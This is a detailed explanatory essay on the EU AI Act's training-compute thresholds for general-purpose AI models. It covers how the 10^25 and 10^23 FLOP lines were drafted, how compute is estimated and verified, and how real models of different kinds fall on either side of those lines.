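The November draft had three grounds for placing a model in the upper class: capability, reach (how widely customers use the model) and a decision by the AI Office that the model was equivalent to either. The negotiators hurriedly deleted the reach ground in the December draft, which still let the Office act on equivalence to "points a) and b)", although point b) was now the Office's own power to decide. Yet the same draft added reach to the definition of systemic risk. Under recital 111 of the final Act, quoted in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), a model may present systemic risks through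 high-impact capabilities or through a significant effect on the EU market "due to its reach".

Other changes were more deliberate. The December draft added the word "cumulative" to November's measure of training compute, which makes it harder to escape the threshold by splitting training into stages. It also expanded the criteria for individual decisions from three short entries to a list covering a model's parameters, data, compute, input and output types, benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools, and business and end users. The presidency had wanted to update thresholds by implementing acts, which involve the member states more closely. Delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto, were a concession to Parliament.

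The December draft drops Spain's plan for outside red-teaming. It requires adversarial testing of upper-class models, but the provider may do it in-house. The draft keeps the basic mechanism from October: duties that add up from one class to the next, a presumption based on compute that the provider can rebut, and a way to designate models below the compute threshold.

Two days after the deal, Hacker called the 10^25 threshold too high. It covered GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others, whereas a threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already showed systemic risks. He urged the Commission to lower it by delegated act. Growing training runs then pushed more models over the threshold, which partly addressed his complaint. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues used outside estimates to count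 eight models from seven developers above it by August 2024.

Growth in training compute did not bring the older models Hacker had named above the line, and much of his case concerned the duties for models below it. He called the minimum standards toothless because they required neither cybersecurity nor safety testing. He wanted mandatory red-teaming for all foundation models, since even smaller ones might help with malware or biochemical terrorism. If he is right about smaller models, the remedy is stronger basic duties, because any compute line leaves some of those models out.

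### The one-billion-parameter recital

The 10^25 threshold separates the upper class from other GPAI models. To help decide which models were general-purpose at all, the negotiators turned to parameter count. The December draft added "significant generality" to the definition and proposed a recital explaining that models with a billion parameters "can display significant generality". The final Act replaced "can" with the stronger "should be considered to".

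A billion parameters was already a low figure. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion and could write passable paragraphs but was unreliable at most other tasks. Size is only one criterion in the recital, and the draft version also suggested letting the Commission update the technical parts of the definition as the technology changed.

### Benchmarks without a pass mark

Under the December text, a model belongs in the upper class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the regulator is to judge by suitable technical methods, including "indicators and benchmarks". The text does not name a test or set a score, so it contains nothing like a band of MMLU results. Compute only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

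The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. A fixed score would have fitted this definition badly. On 6 December, the date of the compromise text, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. A top band based on expert performance would have had almost no room above it even before the Act became law.

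The choice of test was just as unsettled. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists several competing leaderboards and describes HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on seven qualities, including accuracy, robustness, bias and efficiency. A model can do well on one quality and badly on another, so a regulator would have to decide which qualities make a model "high-impact". HELM also showed that testing is expensive and that outsiders struggle to get access to closed models. MMLU covers only text, but the December criteria call for separate capability thresholds for each type of input and output, such as biological sequences.

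Compute also suited the notification procedure. Under the December draft, a provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the conditions for the upper class or of learning that it would meet them. The second trigger was added after November, and compute, unlike a test score, can set it off before training ends.

The negotiators allowed benchmark scores to play a larger part later. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the thresholds and "to supplement benchmarks and indicators". It could therefore add a test-based threshold without reopening the Act, but the Act names no benchmarks, so the Commission would first have to choose the tests and the pass marks. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, objected to the amount of discretion this leaves. He argued that the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities are close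 to circular, so the Commission could in effect conduct industrial policy by deciding which models to designate. The compute threshold limits that discretion somewhat, because companies can check in advance whether their models exceed it.

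## How training compute is counted

To check a model against a compute threshold, the provider has to estimate how many operations the training run takes. The parameter-based method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The hardware-based method starts from the number of chips and how long they run. The European Commission describes both in the annex to its 2025 guidelines. Alexander Erben and colleagues compare them in more detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025. (A 2024 paper on compute and risk has the same main title.)

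### Counting from parameters and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer first runs a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It takes two operations per parameter to carry the error back through the model and two more to calculate the change to the parameter itself. The total is six operations per parameter per token, which gives the formula

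*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

A model with one billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per training token, so it reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13). A smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on more text. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23.

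The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token in longer passages. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

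The error grows if a developer trains mainly on very long passages. The Commission tries to exclude such cases by requiring the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. This looks like a mistake, because practically every language model meets that condition. For a passage of 131,000 tokens, the threshold would be only about 11,000 parameters. In the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the annex cites for the formula, the condition applies instead to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

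For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. Much of the network in such a model is divided into parts called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

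The AI Office specified active parameters in its April 2025 consultation paper. The final annex refers to total parameters but offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, providers can multiply the number of passes by the operations per pass, which has the same effect as counting active parameters.

Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest, for example when adding image recognition to a language model. Erben and colleagues estimate that a frozen parameter takes four operations per token, because the computer does not calculate a change to it. Training 10 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model and freezing the rest therefore takes about 420 billion operations per token, compared with 600 billion for full training.

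### Counting from chips and time

The hardware-based method multiplies four figures:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models.

At 40% utilisation, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds. That is about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a month.

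A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the speed but makes them less precise. A provider that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the chip's 16-bit peak speed in the formula would report half the true total.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because precision has little effect on how much ability a model gains from a given number of operations. However, they suggest an exception for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on very short numbers. They reduce the factor in the parameter formula from 6 to 0.16 because BitNet's operations use about 38 times less energy. This exception conflicts with their rule, since using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations.

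Utilisation is often the least certain of the four figures. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator with a billion parameters took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated about 10^23 FLOP. In April, the AI Office had assumed 56% for the same model and estimated 1.2 × 10^23. At 46% or less, the model would fall below the 10^23 threshold.

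### How closely the two methods agree

The AI Office applied both methods to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The parameter formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP for training on 3 trillion tokens. The other method, based on about 35,000 hours on A100 chips at 56% utilisation, gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, 6% more.

Erben and colleagues compared two methods of estimating training compute for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which suggests that a few differed by more than a factor of two. They cite an earlier analysis in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when the analysts had to guess some of the inputs.

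A very large difference usually means that one of the inputs is wrong. The Commission lists a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours to train on H100 chips, and estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilisation. The parameter formula implies that the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. The Commission's figure is probably too high, because the developer may have run the chips far below 50% utilisation or used some of the hours for other work.

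Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.3 × 10^24.) The researchers call this approach conservative, but here it puts the model below the 10^25 threshold even though one estimate is above it, so a cautious regulator might prefer the higher estimate.

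The Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, but the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. The April paper had accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. With a 30% margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The margin matters only for models close to a threshold, since the two EU thresholds are a factor of 100 apart.

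If regulators had to choose one method, Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware-based one. It is simple, works with any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But chip records do not show how much computation each activity used, which is a problem if the rules exclude some activities. Providers also lack these records when another company's model does work for them over the internet. The parameter-based method can separate the activities, but it requires the provider to disclose the model's design and the size of its training data, which many companies treat as trade secrets.

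### Which computation counts

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first pre-training it on a very large collection of text and then fine-tuning it on smaller, selected sets of examples. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning that an AI model generated it.

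The Act's 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Under Recital 111, this includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission therefore tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models outside the upper class, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Generating synthetic data can therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold but apparently not towards the 10^23 one.

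Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, illustrates the rule. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training the network on the result took only about 10^11, so counting the training step alone would miss more than 99.8% of the computation. The rule also counts the search, because the positions it produced depended on how the network played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

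Reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way to AlphaGo Zero's training, although AlphaGo Zero is not a GPAI model because it can only play Go. The computation a model uses to attempt its training tasks counts under both Erben and colleagues' rule and the Commission's general rule. The stages after pre-training used to take relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, the stages after pre-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

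To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for the figures.

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | Commission, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | Counts | Counts |
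| Generating reusable synthetic data | Does not count | Counts unless the data is public |
| Research experiments and discarded runs | Do not count | Do not count |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Does not count |
| Merging several trained models | Shared training counts once, plus the separate training of each | Training of all the merged models counts |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from finished models | Only the largest model's training counts | Training of all the models counts |

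How synthetic data is counted can change the total greatly. Suppose a provider uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 1 trillion as private training data. Generating the text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on the selected text takes another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would count both amounts, including the compute used to generate the rejected text, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used for training.

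The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but exempts data that is public. Critics of this rule compare reusable synthetic data to text written by people, which adds nothing to a model's training compute. They also point out that an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a text or how many drafts its developer discarded. These are real difficulties, but the Commission's rule is closer to the law because Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text, but this means a provider could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

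Neither approach counts the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model in distillation. Erben and colleagues do count the compute used to run a teacher during training when its outputs are specific to the model it is teaching. They treat other auxiliary models, which help to train a model but do not become part of it, the same way. Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, had a final stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the compute used to run a fixed reference copy of the model. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, yet the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

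Another major difference is how combined models are counted. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten finished models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count 3 × 10^24 and the Commission would count 3 × 10^25. The researchers argue that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but knew of no evidence that developers were doing this. The Commission's rule closes that loophole but may overstate the combined model's abilities.

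The Commission also excludes from the count safety tests, other evaluations, and forward-pass calculations that chips repeat to save memory instead of storing the results. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so a provider using the hardware-based method can overstate its total by a third unless it leaves the repeated work out of the utilisation figure.

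### Checking a declared figure

A provider that notifies the Commission about a model must include its compute estimate and explain how it made that estimate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Act also requires GPAI providers to document training compute, training time and energy consumption, and the AI Office can request further information. The Office sent its first formal requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

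The simplest check is to compare the provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. Smaller differences prove little because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would under-report by a factor of about 1.7, which is within that margin.

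A regulator could also estimate training compute from energy consumption. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 6.9 million chip-hours would use nearly 5 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. If the provider's energy figure were ten times higher, the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. But the provider also supplies the energy figure, and a dishonest provider could adjust all its figures to match.

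Cloud companies could supply independent evidence of training compute, because many developers rent their chips. Billing records show how many chips a customer used, how they were connected and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Erben and colleagues consider this check technically feasible but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data. The check is also weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer splits its training among several cloud companies.

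Staffing limits how many of these checks the AI Office can carry out. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports the size of the Office's evaluation unit shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Finding an undeclared run

If a provider doesn't report a model, the regulator has no declared figure to check and must look for the training run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy data.

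The register would need an entry level low enough to include smaller clusters that can still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed completes such a run in about 69 hours. The 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example have a tenth of that peak speed, so they would have fallen below the reporting level, but they can complete the same run in a month.

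Regulators can also roughly estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because more compute has tended to bring higher scores. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their providers declare. This requires no access to chips or trade secrets. However, better data, better algorithms or distillation could also explain a high score, so an unusual result can justify an information request but does not prove that a provider misreported.

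Some researchers have proposed chips that record their own activity for regulators to inspect. These records could reveal both false compute figures and undeclared training runs, but the technology is not yet available and would require governments and chipmakers worldwide to cooperate. For now, Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is unlikely to be feasible without new laws or international agreements.

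If a provider's false figures are consistent with one another, employees may be the best source of evidence against it, because they can know how long a training run lasted or how much data it used. EU law already protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler reports.

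## The lower line: 10^23 FLOP, and the kinds of model it catches or misses

Article 3(63) of the AI Act does not specify how much generality is "significant", so the European Commission set a two-part test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is normally a GPAI model if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. Language can be text, including computer code, or audio, including speech.

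The Commission calls this test an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is "exceptionally" not a GPAI model if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it can still be one if it does a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an announcement published the same day, states the test as a rule without these exceptions. Since the guidelines are not binding, a provider could also argue before the Court of Justice that the test is based on a misreading of the Act.

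A Commission spokesperson said companies should find the criterion easy to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That is true for the developer of an ordinary chatbot, but unusual models are harder to classify because both exceptions depend on the phrase "significant generality", which the test was meant to clarify. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the phrase is still undefined.

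### Why the threshold rose from 10^22 to 10^23

Recital 98 sets two conditions, a billion parameters and "a large amount of data". To turn them into one number, the Commission looked at how much compute developers typically use to train models of about that size.

The AI Office's April 2025 draft used four reference models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The July list dropped the two models with the least compute and added six language models, all above the 10^23 line, ranging from 1.3 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Of the two models kept from the draft, an image generator is roughly on the line and a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is below it.

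The European Commission explains in a footnote that it made the change because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the smaller models purely for research, so it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reason is about who trained the models rather than what they can do. It makes more sense as a reading of "a large amount of data", if "large" means large by the standards of companies that sell models.

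Those standards keep rising. One model on the April list had 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, while two on the July list had 36 trillion tokens each. If the Commission repeats the survey in a few years, the typical figure will probably be higher again, and raising the threshold would exclude models that are as capable as before. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. The guidelines provide for reviews but do not specify which of these trends should change the threshold.

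The April draft also gave the threshold more legal weight. A model above it that could generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a model below it was presumed not to be. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, lists the change from a presumption to an indicative criterion. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, still describes the July test as a rebuttable presumption. The difference would matter most in court, where a presumption would put the burden of proof on the provider.

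### What a provider has to do above the line

GPAI providers must write two sets of documentation, one for the AI Office and one for companies that build the model into products. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and may not charge for the model.

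The exemption is especially important near the lower line. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI survey, lists 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP, 38 of which anyone could download. About 86% of those 38 were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Being free to download does not by itself qualify a model for the exemption, because the licence must also allow people to use, change and redistribute it.

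A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did, and then only for its own changes. The April draft set this limit at a fixed 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, the new rule allows about a hundred times as much compute as the draft did before the duties begin.

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can already evaluate newer models and restrict their access to the market.

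### How many models are above the line

When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack. Fifteen months earlier, Rahman and colleagues had counted 81 confirmed and 86 possible models. The confirmed total was doubling about once a year. If that pace continued, it would have passed 500 by December 2026. Epoch AI's whole database, which includes small and historical models, held more than 3,600 by October 2026.

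These totals are only a rough guide to how many models the Act covers. They include models that do not generate any of the listed outputs and models that nobody has offered in the EU, and they leave out models that Epoch AI has not found. The compute estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of three, so a model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could have used anywhere from about 7 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

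Small companies can also afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2023 prices. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the run takes about 69,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Of the 81 models confirmed in 2024, 69 were language models and another five handled both language and images. The other seven (9%) used no language or text data. The second condition therefore doesn't change how most models above the threshold are classified.

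### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten hypothetical models. Nine were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and one with 10^22.

| Model | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission | GPAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of internet text | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text with 10^22 FLOP, with few abilities | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
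| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | No |
| Generates sound effects and poor-quality speech | Yes | No |

Seven of the ten examples meet the criterion, but the European Commission excludes six of them because they do only a narrow set of tasks. Exceptions are probably much rarer in practice, since the examples are deliberately awkward and most large models are language models. Still, the examples show how much the classification of models other than chatbots depends on also checking their range of tasks.

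Two of the six examples, models that sharpen or repair photographs, should not have needed an exception, because the criterion covers models that generate images from text and these start from an image. The Commission treats both as meeting the criterion because they "can generate images". That was the wording of the April draft, and the Commission seems to have kept the reasoning after changing the wording. The outcome is the same, but a provider reading the examples could conclude that any image output is enough to meet the criterion.

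In April, the AI Office also suggested that a model trained only on code might not count as general-purpose, since coding was "a narrow set of tasks". The July guidelines drop this example and count code as text, without addressing whether coding is narrow. A model that writes programs can indirectly do anything a program can do, so coding is hard to compare with a narrow task like transcription.

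None of the ten examples covers the opposite exception, a model below the threshold that is general enough to count anyway. In a closer example, the April draft classified a speech model as general-purpose. The model lacked the listed outputs but did as well as text models across a similar range of benchmarks. The final criterion includes speech, so that model no longer needs an exception.

### Real models of other kinds

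The Commission's hypothetical models use far more training compute than many real models of the same kind. The table below applies the criterion to models whose developers have published enough information to estimate their compute. The figures are rough calculations from model size, training data or chip time, except those for ESM3, AlphaGo Zero and ViT-22B.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Listed output | Range of tasks | Result |
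|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, largest version studied (images) | 5 × 10^22 | Yes | Many kinds of picture | Below the threshold |
| Movie Gen (video) | Above 10^23 | Yes | Many kinds of video, some editing | Meets the criterion |
| Whisper (transcription) | Below 4 × 10^21 | Yes | Transcribing and translating speech | Below the threshold, and narrow |
| Moshi (spoken conversation) | About 10^23 | Yes | Open-ended conversation | On the line |
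| MusicGen (music) | 6 × 10^21 | No | Instrumental music | Fails both conditions |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 1.07 × 10^24 | No | Many tasks within protein science | Fails on output |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | Many tasks within genetics | Fails on output |
| GraphCast (weather) | At most 2.1 × 10^22 | No | Global forecasts | Fails both conditions |
| AlphaGo Zero (games) | Above 10^23 | No | Go | Fails on output |
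| OpenVLA (robot arms) | Just under 10^23 | No | Many movements of an arm | Fails both conditions |
| ViT-22B (image analysis) | Above 10^23 | No | Many tasks within vision | Fails on output |

**Images and video.** The threshold is based mainly on language models, which make up seven of the Commission's eight reference models, so it is a weak guide to when an image generator becomes versatile. The eighth is an image generator with a billion parameters, trained with about 10^23 FLOP. In 2024 Stability AI described a version of Stable Diffusion 3 with eight times as many parameters, trained with half as much compute. Both models can draw almost anything a user describes, but the larger one is clearly below the threshold.

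Video generators need more compute because each clip contains many frames. Meta trained Movie Gen, which has 30 billion parameters, on up to 6,144 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about 11 hours. Most commercial developers publish much less than Meta. Rahman and colleagues, for example, could not confirm the compute used to train Runway's Gen-2. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what such companies tell the AI Office.

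OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text. Its first version was trained on about 270 million 30-second clips, counting repeats, and the parameter formula gives less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The Commission's example of a transcription model has at least 250 times as much. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, can hold a spoken conversation. It was built from a text model with 7 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion training tokens, which took about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Further training on millions of hours of audio brought the total to around the threshold. A provider in that position would have to estimate its compute carefully, even though the criterion is meant to detect abilities like conversation.

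Meta's MusicGen is well below the threshold and does not produce convincing vocals, so it meets neither the compute condition nor the output condition. A commercial generator that sings can meet the output condition, because the Commission treats sung lyrics as speech. Bird & Bird understand the exclusion for music to apply where the user supplies the words. Their reading does not settle whether the exclusion covers a model that writes its own lyrics, which is a language task.

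**Proteins and genomes.** EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, which designs proteins. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Not every model in the field uses this much compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than 10^22 FLOP.

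Both large models write strings of letters that stand for amino acids or DNA bases, and they learn much as language models do. Rahman and colleagues count models that predict protein sequences as language models. But the Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A DNA sequence stores information, but a model cannot use it for tasks such as summarising a contract. On that reading, neither model generates language, and their providers would have no GPAI duties for them unless the Commission considered a wide range of biological tasks enough to make a model general-purpose.

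This decision also affects the upper class, because only a GPAI model can be a GPAI model with systemic risk. A specialised biology model that is too narrow for the lower class therefore cannot enter the upper one, no matter how much compute it used or how dangerous its designs are. Yet the Act's criteria for designating models in the upper class mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. Those criteria can apply to a general model that also handles proteins, but perhaps not to the specialised models that handle them best.

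Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 32 of Google's own chips for about four weeks. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. GraphCast predicts many quantities, including temperature, wind and humidity, but they are all parts of one forecast. The compute condition and the output condition both exclude it, which is sensible.

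The first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which could play only Go. They are the clearest evidence that training compute alone is a poor guide to the range of tasks a model can do. Without the output condition, the Commission would have had to rely on judgement to exclude them.

OpenVLA, a robot-control model that university researchers and their partners released in 2024, is harder to classify. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, which took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and added roughly 1.2 × 10^22 of training on robot demonstrations, for a total just under 10^23. The model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and produces seven numbers that move a robot arm. It doesn't meet the output criterion because it no longer answers in words. Google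 DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 generates language because it writes out its reasoning before it moves. Two robots that do the same household tasks could therefore be classified differently because one of them writes down its plan.

ViT-22B, a Google image-analysis model with 22 billion parameters, converts pictures into numerical descriptions that other developers can use to identify objects, outline them or judge their distance. It fits the older idea of a foundation model well, but the criterion leaves such models out, unless someone invokes the exception, because they generate neither language nor pictures.

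### Large narrow models and small general ones

The Commission can correct the first kind of error, in which a large but narrow model meets the criterion, by looking at what the model does. Such errors should be uncommon for now, because Whisper and MusicGen are far below 10^23 FLOP and the largest specialised models in the table do not generate a listed output. They will become more common if developers of speech and music models keep increasing their compute.

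The provider, though, first decides whether its own model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission only about models in the upper class, so a company that decides its model falls outside the lower class doesn't have to tell anyone, but it risks a fine if the Commission later disagrees. A cautious company may therefore document a transcription model that it could have left out, while others may call a fairly general model narrow.

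The threshold can also miss general-purpose models, and this error is easier to overlook because the regulator has no obvious reason to examine a model below the line. The Commission's list likely includes one, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. These figures match the published details of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU. GPT-3, which few would deny was general-purpose, scored 43.9% with about four times as much compute.

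Recital 98 and the guidelines also conflict on the same model. It has well over a billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by most standards, so it seems to be general under the recital but not under the guidelines' criterion. The conflict is reversed for another model on the list, which has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but exceeds 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A court would give the recital more weight than the guidelines, so a model just below the compute threshold could still be classed as general-purpose.

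Models trained with much less compute can also be broad. In 2022 DeepMind trained Gato, a single model with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks that included playing video games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of them. The parameter formula gives about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a twenty-seventh of the threshold. Many of the tasks resembled one another and Gato's conversation was poor, so whether it performed "competently" would have been open to dispute. The Act would not have covered Gato because it remained a research project, but it might cover a commercial successor.

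These misses matter less at the lower line than they would at the upper one, because the loss is mostly paperwork. A low threshold would bring in more of it but would also cover more university groups and small firms. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the move to 10^23 means fewer models will count as general-purpose than companies had expected.

### Is language a good sign of generality?

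The European Commission argues that no other type of output gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language does. One practical reason to agree is that a user can state almost any intellectual task in words and get a useful answer in words, so a model that handles language well can move from tax law to recipes without any change to its design. A weather model cannot accept such requests. The condition is also easy to check, since a provider knows what its model produces, and it excludes Go-playing programs and protein models without any testing.

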